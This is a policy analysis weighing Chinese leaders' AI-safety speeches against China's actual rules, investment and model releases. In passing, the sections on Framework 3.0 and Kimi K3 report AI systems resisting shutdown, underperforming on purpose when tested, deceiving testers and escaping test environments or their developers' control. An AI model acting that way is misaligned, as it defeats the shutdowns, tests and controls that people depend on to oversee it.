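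| Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Yes | Yes | Yes, in similar words | Yes |
| AI "always under human control" | No | No | No | Yes |
| Share of text about risk | 11% | 5% | 7% | 13% |

Each share is the percentage of Chinese characters, excluding punctuation, that fall in passages on risk and regulation. For the April readout, the total includes only what Xi said. For WAIC, the passages are the same ones counted earlier in the official English text, where they made up 12 per cent.

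The January and July conference speeches cover many technologies, so their low shares do not show much about AI. The April session and WAIC make the best comparison because both were about AI alone.

| Subject | Politburo, April 2025 | WAIC, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and regulation | 11% | 13% |
| Development in China and generally | 43% | 16% |
| International cooperation | 13% | 30% |
| Other | 33% | 41% |

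Xi devoted almost the same share of each text to risk, but the domestic text had much more about development and less about cooperation. The real gap on development is probably wider, because the "other" row for April includes an overview of China's progress in AI. This suggests that foreign audiences hear much less from Xi about China's wish to win than the Politburo does.

The counts have limits. One text is a summary and the other is a complete speech, and AI advanced during the fifteen months between them. If the editors of the April readout cut the passage on risk as heavily as the editors of the January readout did, Xi may have said more about danger at home than abroad. The counts also give every sentence equal weight, although "loss of control", which is only two characters in Chinese, matters more than a long list of ethical standards.

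The table of phrases is less favourable to Xi. He told only the foreign audience that AI must always be under human control, and used the vaguer word "controllable" with the Politburo and the scientists. He also placed risk earlier when speaking to foreigners than at home, where he had put it last or second to last.

Xi also explains international governance differently to each audience. At WAIC he presented it as a way to spread the benefits of AI fairly. He told the scientists that China should take part to publicise its proposals and increase its "discourse power and influence in the making of international rules". Both explanations can be true, but a foreign negotiator would learn more about China's aims from the second.

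### Numbers for growth

The central plan for AI is the AI Plus initiative, which aims to bring AI into nearly every part of the economy and society. China's State Council's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), which the government released on 26 August 2025, sets these goals:

- By 2027, the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents will exceed 70 per cent.
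- By 2030, it will exceed 90 per cent.
- By 2035, China will have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

The plan has six areas of action, from science to global cooperation, and eight kinds of support, the last of which is security. Officials are to strengthen the security of models, data and infrastructure, and to prevent risks from opaque models. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council asks for better laws, ethical codes and security assessments. It sets no numerical targets for any of these tasks.

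The government could easily set a numerical target, such as requiring independent testers to examine 90 per cent of new frontier models before release by 2027. The plan does ask for systems to assess what models can do, but to help improve their capabilities. Much of what it says about security is about using AI for purposes such as policing, disaster prevention and national security.

Foreign reports can make the targets sound even more sweeping. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), a South China Morning Post report, describes a goal of integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. The State Council's figure is for devices and agents, so widespread use of AI assistants on phones could bring China close to it even if many factories still worked in the old way.

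The targets also measure how widely people use AI and don't specify how capable it should be. China could in principle reach 90 per cent with today's models, even if every country stopped training more powerful ones, so a slowdown in frontier AI would conflict less with the headline targets than one might expect. Similarly, according to an earlier DigiChina forum on the April session, Beijing had chosen to spread technology and improve access to computing power and data instead of concentrating resources on a few selected companies building human-level AI. But a slowdown would still conflict with other parts of the plan, which call for better basic models, new chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

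The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, makes AI Plus a top national priority. The government also promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Xi used the same phrase with the Politburo six weeks earlier.

AI safety also entered a Five-Year Plan for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). This matters more than a mention in most speeches because the plan sets the whole government's agenda until 2030. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the plan also points to its support for "sandbox regulation", in which companies try out new products under supervision, and "trigger-based regulation", which presumably applies only when a product crosses some threshold. Both could catch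 dangerous products, but they would also let companies start sooner than if they needed permission in advance.

The Star's report linked the plan's emphasis on "orderly" AI to growing global anxiety about the technology. That anxiety may partly explain the emphasis, but "orderly" can also mean avoiding the waste Xi complained about in January, so orderly development could still be fast.

Counts of AI mentions are even less reliable for plans than for speeches. Concordia AI examined "all 30 mentions" of AI in the Five-Year Plan, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)* put the number in the draft at more than 50. Legislators may have removed some mentions, but it seems more likely that the two organisations counted different terms.

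### Li Qiang and the legislature

As premier, Li presents a work report to the legislature every March. In 2025 he said the government would continue the AI Plus drive and support the wide use of large models. The 2026 report highlighted the goal of a "smart economy", according to China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026). But at WAIC, between the two reports, Li named risks and called for human control.

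Li's choice of headlines therefore fits the common suspicion better than Xi's speeches do. But a work report covers the whole economy, and a premier with only a few sentences for AI will naturally use them for the government's main goal. A word count would mostly measure how many other subjects Li had to cover.

The AI Plus plan is a fairer comparison because it is entirely about AI and came from the State Council, which Li heads, exactly a month after the WAIC speech. The plan and the speech both call AI a benefit to be shared, promise help for developing countries, and support open-source models and a global framework for governance. The plan's passage on global cooperation even calls for countries to assess the risks of AI together. The main difference is that the plan gives Li's officials percentages and dates.

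The government publishes these targets in English, so foreign readers can see its ambitions for AI as well as its worries. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), which appeared on the government's English website, reports the goals for 2027. In November 2025, an official of China's internet regulator told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that China would continue to prioritise AI development in the new Five-Year Plan and that innovation must go together with responsibility (Li Jing, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*, 2025).

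### Why a warning to officials can count for more

A warning about AI earns much less goodwill from officials than from foreigners, and it may slow growth. Officials treat Xi's speeches as instructions, and the party makes sure they read them. The July conference speech went on sale as a booklet within a week, according to Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026). An official who hears that AI is dangerous may approve fewer projects or inspect more companies, so a leader who wanted only growth would have a reason not to mention the danger.

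A leader also shares more aims with subordinates than with rivals, so what he says can tell them more, even when it commits him to nothing. Xi and his officials don't agree on everything, as his complaints about wasted money show, but he depends on them to carry out his policies. If he exaggerated a risk, they would spend time and money on the wrong problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China's leaders seriously fear losing control of AI. A speech at WAIC would leave that estimate unchanged. At a party meeting, fearful leaders might give the warning 60 per cent of the time and unconcerned ones 20 per cent. Hearing it there would raise the estimate to

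(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56.

The result depends on how often unconcerned leaders would say the same thing. Chinese speeches on technology tend to include a few sentences on risk near the end, which speechwriters may add out of habit. If unconcerned leaders would give the warning half the time, the estimate rises only to about 34 per cent. The repeated phrases about monitoring and early warning are probably closer to this case. The January mention of loss of control was less routine, but it was about technology in general.

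Publishing Xi's remarks in Qiushi further weakens them as evidence. The party knows that foreign analysts read the journal, and CGTN advertised the article to them. Xi's staff also had four months to edit the text before publication, so they could have added or sharpened the warning for foreign readers. Outsiders can't rule this out without a recording of the meeting. But if the published text is accurate, Xi gave the warning when it could not win him credit abroad, and the government then left it out of the readout.

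Officials may also welcome a warning for reasons unrelated to runaway AI. The remedies in the domestic texts, such as monitoring, registration and accountability for companies, all give the state more power over the technology industry, so a leader who cared only about that power would give much the same speech.

Even a sincere warning at home would show only that the leadership is worried, not that it is willing to slow down. The domestic texts reach level 2 on the scale of restraint, like most of the foreign ones. Beijing has ordered ministries and companies to build better models and larger computing clusters. If it were preparing to accept a slower pace, it would eventually have to tell them. In the speeches and plans published so far, it tells them to develop both the technology and the rules faster.

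## What China did: rules, investment and model releases

The warnings in Chinese leaders' speeches would be more credible if China had followed them with actions that required sacrifice. An action is strong evidence of restraint if it made the government or its companies give something up, applied to the development of frontier models and not just their use, and would not have happened without the speeches. None of China's main actions in 2025 and 2026 clearly meets all three conditions.

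| Act | Cost | What it applies to | Likely without the speeches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Low, since it isn't binding | Development and use | Yes |
| Testing and registration of public AI services | Moderate; can delay a launch | Use | Yes |
| Safety association and company pledges | Low | Development, including frontier risks | Unclear |
| Spending on computing and chips | High, but it buys speed | Development and use | Yes |
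| Release of Kimi K3 | High for the company, but it adds speed | Development | Yes |
| Limits on foreign access to models (reported plan) | Possibly high | Spread of frontier models | Probably |

### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

On 14 September 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the third edition of its guide to AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee had also published the first two editions in September, in 2024 and 2025, and it released the third at the opening of an annual cybersecurity week. The release may therefore not have been a reply to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown two days earlier, although the Foreign Ministry cited the Framework the day after it was published.

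The Framework is not legally binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that it "is not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). A company that ignores it may therefore have a harder time with its regulator. Parts of it could become binding later. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first edition as a "toolbox" whose main value was to prepare for more detailed rules. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) likewise treats the second edition as a roadmap for technical standards.

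TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three classes.

| Class | What it covers | Example related to control |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities | A model deceives its testers or refuses instructions |
| Application | Misuse of AI; failures of AI agents and robots | An agent with a legitimate task launches a cyberattack on its own |
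| Secondary | Effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | AI escapes human control |

In his WAIC speech in July, Xi Jinping used two of these categories when he referred to "inherent and secondary risks". According to Wen, the 2024 edition covered inherent and application risks and the 2025 edition added secondary risks, so Xi was probably borrowing the regulators' vocabulary. If he meant the words as the regulators do, both terms cover part of what foreign researchers call loss of control. A model that won't shut down is an inherent risk, and AI escaping human control altogether is a secondary one.

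The drafters are much more specific about such dangers than any Chinese leader has been in public. They cite industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. They conclude that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests.

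The document also comes closer than Xi did to addressing the pace of AI development. The preface says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models improve themselves, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. Although this concern could support an argument for slowing down, the document makes AI innovation and development the "first priority" and recommends a tolerant attitude to research. Its only commitment on catastrophic risks is to study principles that countries might agree on.

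The Framework's list of inherent risks includes "individual countries" using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, a clear reference to the United States. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", the Framework can put American chip controls in the same category as a model that deceives its testers.

The leaders' speeches probably influenced the wording of the 2026 edition. The drafters say they are looking for answers to four "questions of the times", presumably the four Xi asked in Shanghai, and they repeat the list of safeguards he proposed there. But the concern about losing control of AI is older. In 2024 the drafters said they could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report.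 This was almost two years before Xi is first known to have spoken specifically of losing control of AI, so he seems to have followed the specialists on this subject.

That sequence makes it less likely that Xi's warning was meant only for foreigners, since officials had been working on the problem for some time. Still, the Framework doesn't burden companies much. A company that follows it has to pay for tests and staff, but it can keep training larger models.

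Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, acknowledged that China still lacked regular professional testing of training data for contamination, of open-source components for backdoors and of the strength of models' guardrails, according to China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). By the logic of Ding Xuexiang's brakes metaphor, this gap is a reason for China not to accelerate AI development yet.

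### Testing and registration

China's binding AI rules apply mainly to services offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before it can legally launch the service. But the Measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a very dangerous model for its own use without registering it.

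The testing also covers much more than the risk of losing control of AI. The Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine the state. Chinese leaders would have wanted these rules even if loss of control did not concern them.

A newer national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out safety requirements for the same kind of service. The two agencies issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Xi led the Politburo's study session on AI the day it was issued and asked for faster work on rules, but his speech cannot have produced this standard because standards take months to draft.

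In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and listed "operational loss of control" among the risks, The Straits Times reported. Users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines could affect how companies design frontier models, since many now work as agents. They came two months before Xi's speech in Shanghai, but his warning at the January Politburo meeting may have had some influence.

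China has no comprehensive AI law. In August Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, said the government was speeding up research into one, but a law could still be years away. An article on AI that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It calls for risk monitoring and safety supervision, but also for state support of algorithms, training data and computing power.

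### No known limit on training

China appears to have no rule that caps the size of a training run or requires a developer to halt when a model reaches a danger threshold. The Framework isn't binding, so it could not impose a halt even if it recommended one. The registration rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, after it has trained the model. Xiaomeng Lu's July description of the requirements on foundation models as "modest" therefore still holds.

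A halt rule would need a definition of danger, someone to measure it and an authority that could stop the work. China has parts of this. The Framework grades risks by the setting in which AI operates, how widely people use it and how intelligent it is, then matches safeguards to the grade. The intelligence criterion is the closest thing to a capability threshold. The government could require a developer to stop training when a model reaches the top grade, and the "trigger-based regulation" in the Five-Year Plan might offer a legal template.

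Testing under the Framework combines self-assessment by companies, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, according to Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the Framework. Outside testers could in principle look for dangerous abilities during training. However, Reuters noted that China had not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated. Without such monitors or something similar, foreign governments would have to take a Chinese company's word that it had stopped.

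Li also said that regulators should "run alongside" the technology and use sandboxes to give companies room for mistakes. Such a regulator can spot trouble early, but aims to keep up with companies rather than slow them down.

### The safety association and the company pledges

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. Its main public event that year was a session at WAIC on 26 July, with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and two other winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. An official from a research centre of the national planning agency also spoke, so the network has some government backing.

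At the session, a group led by Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government think tank, published safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. The commitments built on a December 2024 pledge and added a promise to guard against frontier AI risks, according to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). Yu's think tank planned to work with the signatories to disclose what they had done and test the results.

The commitments are unusual among Chinese measures because they directly address the development of frontier models. But they are voluntary, so a company that breaks them risks mainly its reputation. Published test results would make the commitments more demanding, because outsiders could see which companies had kept them.

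Founding the association is also the act most likely to share a motive with the speeches. Foreign safety institutes needed a Chinese partner, and Beijing wanted to join their discussions. A government would have founded such a body whether it only wanted to look responsible or wanted its scientists to learn from foreign research. The association's budget and the number of frontier models it tests would help to show which motive was behind it.

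### Spending on computing and chips

The largest sums have gone into making AI more capable and more widely available. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on cloud computing and AI infrastructure, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years. The state has also funded domestic chips through its semiconductor fund, whose third phase, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan.

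China's new Five-Year Plan treats models, chips, cloud computing and applications as parts of one strategy, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report (Yao, 2026). The report concludes that promoting development has become the central theme of AI policy worldwide since 2025, while security has lost some emphasis. It describes a sharper shift in the West than in China, and cites the Chinese government's continued work on safety rules.

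These investments are expensive, but they make China's commitment to growth more credible, not its warnings. Once Alibaba has paid for its data centres, it will want to use them, and it would lose money if a slowdown left them idle. That loss might be limited, because the chips that train a new model can also run an existing one. A company could accept a halt in frontier training and still sell AI services from its data centres. A spending total therefore doesn't show how much of the investment depends on building more powerful models.

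The chip programme would probably exist even without a race to build frontier AI. American export controls gave Beijing a reason to make its own chips, and factories, phones and the army need them too. Some Chinese AI chips are also used abroad. Yao's team mentions a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. This fits the leadership's stated interest in spreading AI, since a government concerned only with training the best model would have kept scarce chips at home.

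Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that Chinese developers may need to speed up (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit if they did.

Some companies are openly pursuing the self-improvement that the Framework calls for people to watch. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the idea of AI that improves itself "very plain", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). That same month, November 2026, the party journal Qiushi warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and which threatens human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but the article did not call for slowing down. The companies'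 openness about their plans suggests that they did not expect the government to stop them.

### Kimi K3

On 17 July 2026, the day Xi spoke in Shanghai about early warning and loss of control, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight model and said its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Moonshot scheduled the download for 27 July, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026).

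DigiChina called the timing "seemingly coordinated", but the government may not have arranged it. WAIC is a trade fair as well as a diplomatic event, so any Chinese company with a new model had a commercial reason to launch it that week. The organisers said that more than 260 large AI models were making their debut there (Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3*).

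Even so, the government evidently did not ask Moonshot to wait until it had built the emergency system Xi was describing, although it had ten days between the announcement and the download to do so. A month before the launch, by contrast, the American government had made Anthropic temporarily withdraw Fable and another model, Mythos. That order was costly and affected frontier models directly, although it came from an administration that opposed global limits on AI. A government's speeches about restraint are therefore an unreliable guide to whether it restrains its companies.

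In August, after Moonshot's planned release date, K3 got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. In September, the Framework said, without naming K3, that users can remove or weaken the safeguards of open models and that developers cannot update every copy.

There are also safety arguments for open models. In July, AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's control broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to investigate because American models with tighter restrictions proved less useful. The Framework also criticises closed models, whose safety rules outsiders can't easily inspect.

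Beijing has reasons besides safety to support open models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes that their popularity gives China a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on its technology, while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking. Banning the release of the most powerful open models would mean giving up some of that influence, so a ban would be credible evidence that Beijing takes AI risk seriously.

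So far regulators have focused on users of open models. In the interview with Wen, state television's presenter said the Framework sets "red lines" for downloading and using these models (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Such rules can deter Chinese companies from careless use but have little effect on users abroad.

### Reported limits on foreign access

Nine days before the K3 launch, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Officials had discussed these limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The report did not name Moonshot, whose plan to offer K3 for download in late July suggests that no general ban was in force by then.

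Under such limits, Chinese companies would lose foreign customers and some of their influence over developers abroad. If the leadership accepted these losses to keep dangerous models from spreading, that would be the clearest sign yet that it was acting on its warnings.

The reported motives for the plan were national security and control over advanced technology. Concern about powerful American models such as Mythos had strengthened the case for protecting China's own. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Mythos and an OpenAI model could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, compares the Chinese plan to Washington's recent moves and thinks both governments increasingly regard the best models as strategic assets. Beijing could have wanted such a policy for these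 reasons even if no Chinese leader had ever mentioned losing control of AI.

The limits would reduce the number of people abroad who could misuse or modify a Chinese model. They would not stop a company from training a better one and might help it do so, because a company that stopped giving away its best model could charge for it and spend the extra income on the next one.

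## What the speeches have in common, and four explanations of them

Chinese officials have warned foreigners about AI for more than three years, but they have rarely gone beyond level 2 on the scale of restraint. Of the sixteen statements below, the only one at level 3 is the agreement on nuclear weapons that Xi Jinping reached with Joe Biden in 2024.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Danger named | Remedy | Level |
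|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun | UN Security Council | Misuse by terrorists; risks beyond human control | Testing; an ability to stop AI | 2 |
| October 2023 | Xi Jinping | Belt and Road Forum | Unpredictable risks; misuse | Testing by level of risk; human control; a UN-based institution | 2 |
| November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui | Bletchley Park summit | AI leaving human control | Risk management; a broad international mechanism | 2 |
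| January 2024 | Li Qiang | Davos (answer) | Risks to security and ethics | Human control; an undefined red line | 2 |
| July 2024 | Li Qiang | WAIC | Challenges in law, security, employment and ethics | An international mechanism | 1 |
| November 2024 | Xi Jinping | Biden, in Lima | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | Human control of that decision | 3 |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang | Davos (answer) | Unnamed risks; disorderly competition | Regulation at home; UN rules | 2 |
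| February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing | Paris summit | Unspecified challenges | Better global governance | 1 |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang | WAIC | Hallucination, deepfakes, proliferation | Human control; a global framework | 2 |
| June 2026 | Li Qiang | Summer Davos, Dalian | Losing control of technology | Faster rule-making | 1 |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | WAIC | Loss of control; misuse; inherent and secondary risks | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | 2 |
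| 14 September 2026 | Guo Jiakun | Reporters | None | Open and inclusive development | None |
| 15 September 2026 | Guo Jiakun | Reporters | Loss of control; misuse | Safeguards; rules at home | 2 |
| 24 September 2026 | Xi Jinping | Trump, in Washington | Misuse | Joint prevention; human control | 2 |
| November 2026 | Xi Jinping | Trump, in Shenzhen | Safety risks | Coordination; human control | 2 |
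| 8 December 2026 | Mao Ning | Reporters | Loss of control | Safeguards; talks at the UN | 2 |

### Constants and differences

Officials repeatedly say that the UN should have a central role, that every country should have equal access to AI, that governments should not restrict technology exports, and that humans should stay in control. The first three points concern who governs AI and who gets it, and only the last is about danger, so an official can deliver most of the standard message without mentioning any risk.

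China's position on exports has become harder to defend because, by late October 2026, it had new AI export controls of its own. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described them in a headline as "not the end of open weight". Beijing can still object to American controls, but it can no longer object to AI export controls in principle.

Higher-ranking speakers have not given more serious warnings. In 2023 an ambassador and a vice minister both spoke of AI escaping human control, but Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier, did not name a specific danger in Paris. Xi has been the most consistent, with all five of his statements at level 2 or above. Li has alternated between levels 2 and 1.

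The audience seems to matter more. Li and Ding left AI's dangers out of their prepared speeches at Davos and raised them only when taking questions. The one level 3 commitment came from a meeting where the other side wanted the same limit.

The levels show no upward trend over time, but the dangers officials name have changed. In 2023 they spoke of losing control of AI. From January 2024 to July 2025 they still called for human control, but named its loss as a danger only in the case of nuclear weapons. Since June 2026 they have named loss of control as a danger in four of seven statements.

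### Four explanations and their predictions

China specialists have offered four main explanations for the speeches. The third has two versions, which need separate tests.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growing concern about dangerous AI | Warnings appear at home first and grow with capability | First part mostly holds; second part holds only for 2026 |
| A bid for leadership among developing countries | Access outweighs pace | Holds, but other explanations predict it too |
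| Slowing a rival that is ahead | Warnings fade as Chinese models near the frontier | Fails |
| Weakening American chip controls | Complaints last as long as the controls do | Holds for the complaints, but doesn't explain the warnings |
| Routine balancing language | Wording hardly changes | Holds for most phrases, but not for "loss of control" |

### Growing concern

MIRI presents the speeches as evidence that China wants "to coordinate on the problem of AI". In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute calls Xi's July remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest suggested that the scientists behind China's AI safety association, who seem genuinely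 worried about catastrophic risks, might be influencing the leadership.

If concern drives the speeches, the warnings should have appeared in China first, and among scientists they did. Carnegie Endowment researchers found that prominent Chinese computer scientists and policy advisers began to discuss the safety of frontier AI publicly around 2020. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), Matt Sheehan writes that he believes the formula about keeping AI "always under human control" dates from 2021. An expert committee of China's science ministry used it that year in a set of ethical norms, two years before Xi put it in his Global AI Governance Initiative.

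The party's own texts also fit, though less closely. In 2024 its Third Plenum, a major policy meeting, called for an "AI safety supervision system", while Li's speech to foreigners in Shanghai that year reached only level 1. Xi warned the Politburo about loss of control in January 2026, almost six months before he warned foreigners, but he was talking about future technologies in general.

Warnings should also have grown as AI became more capable. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thinks they did, and the change between 2025 and 2026 supports her. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that its indices of frontier risk had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. But Chinese diplomats talked about control in 2023, when Chinese models were well behind, and said less about it in early 2025, as DeepSeek was catching up. The hosts' choice of topics probably explains part of that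 dip.

Other analysts think Chinese leaders are worried mainly about political control. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that Americans debate safety versus speed, while China debates control versus speed, where control means the party's command of information, data and social order.

Her main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk and began with political security. He feared, for example, that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership and more domestic technology, and he did not suggest slowing AI development.

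Alvin Wang Graylin, who also works with the Asia Society, heard much the same in Shanghai, where people close to China's regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He concluded that foreign proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks was more likely to succeed. Sheehan adds that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI was mostly about content. The emergency system Xi promised in Shanghai may therefore deal with banned speech as much as loss of control over AI.

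Graylin's account may already be out of date on regulators. Within two months of the conference, China's internet regulator had flagged loss of control and the potential misuse of AI in biology, and Framework 3.0 had described models deceiving their testers. Lee acknowledges this work but thinks the people behind it have far less power than the security and industrial ministries. The concern therefore looks real, and fear of rogue AI is probably a growing but still minor part of it.

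Sheehan gives a reason it could grow quickly. He told Derek Thompson in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Americans fit every safety incident into a story about approaching human-level AI, while China's political leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. They may be slow to become alarmed, but a serious accident could change their minds.

### A bid for leadership

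*Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes how an event that grew out of domestic industrial policy became a platform for offering developing countries an alternative to Western governance. Kendra Schaefer and Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum on Xi's speech, also see developing countries as the intended audience. Alex Colville of the China Media Project traces the ambition to 2017, when China's first national AI plan named higher international status as the main benefit of AI. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI could have a "lead goose effect", after the goose that sets the flock's course.

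This explanation predicts that the speeches will give more weight to access to AI than to the pace of its development, and they do. In July, Xi devoted more than twice as many words to cooperation as to risk, and he gave numbers only for his promises of access. None of the sixteen statements contains a proposal to slow AI.

But a government with no interest in leadership might also talk about access, because other governments want access. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 submissions beforehand. According to Graylin, most non-government groups put safety first, while governments prioritised building their ability to use AI.

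If governments mostly want access, a country courting them has little reason to warn them of risks. Colville, who summarizes Beijing's priorities as "China first, not safety first", answers that buyers of Chinese AI need reassurance. In late 2025 he found an official commentary which said that the second edition of China's AI safety framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand abroad.

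The wish to reassure customers can explain most of what officials say abroad, including the calls for human control, but not Xi's January warning to the Politburo, which customers could not hear at the time. Leadership therefore explains the speeches' emphasis well, but it can't be the only reason Chinese leaders talk about danger.

Promises of access are also fairly easy for China to make. Sheehan suspects that Beijing will follow through on them less than it did on its Belt and Road infrastructure projects, because China's economy has slowed and government revenue has fallen.

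### Chips and a rival that is ahead

China's warnings became more explicit as its models caught up with American ones. If its motive were to slow a race it was losing, the warnings should have faded. Xi spoke of loss of control in the same week that Moonshot announced its near-frontier model Kimi K3. Qi, in Global Times, cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in 2026.

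The gap can also be measured in chips. Graylin heard in Shanghai that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the world's best and that Chinese laboratories still train their frontier models largely on foreign chips abroad. If China's government expected its shortage of advanced chips to hurt more in future, it might still want its rival to slow down. But then it should have asked for a slowdown, or at least welcomed one when Dario Amodei proposed it, and Chinese officials have done neither.

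Chinese laboratories may not want American companies to stop working on new models, because they would then have less to copy. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that the laboratories see themselves as "fast followers" that can piggyback on American work on alignment and security.

The second version is more plausible, because China's main complaint is about the controls themselves. Graylin found that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance, and that the most common request was to take companies off the lists. Several people told him that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, since laboratories short of chips are more likely to cut corners on testing. Sceptics could see such arguments as using concern about safety to get chips. Graylin thinks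 the sceptics are "right about motive but wrong about consequence", because some deals could leave both sides better able to check each other.

But the speeches show little sign of that argument. Officials from Zhang Jun to Xi have complained about the controls, but they have not said that the controls make AI more dangerous. The speeches mostly present the warnings and the complaints without linking them. Guo and Mao did not mention chips when they replied to calls for a slowdown. The wish to end the controls therefore explains one of the constants, but it does little to explain why leaders warn about loss of control.

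The controls complicate any judgement of how China responded to Amodei. Some readers take Guo's "fear-mongering" reply in September as proof that China opposes any pause. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia made the narrower claim that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The reason, Peter Salib writes in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), is that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington could still get a mutual deal by threatening trade restrictions that would throttle Chinese AI.

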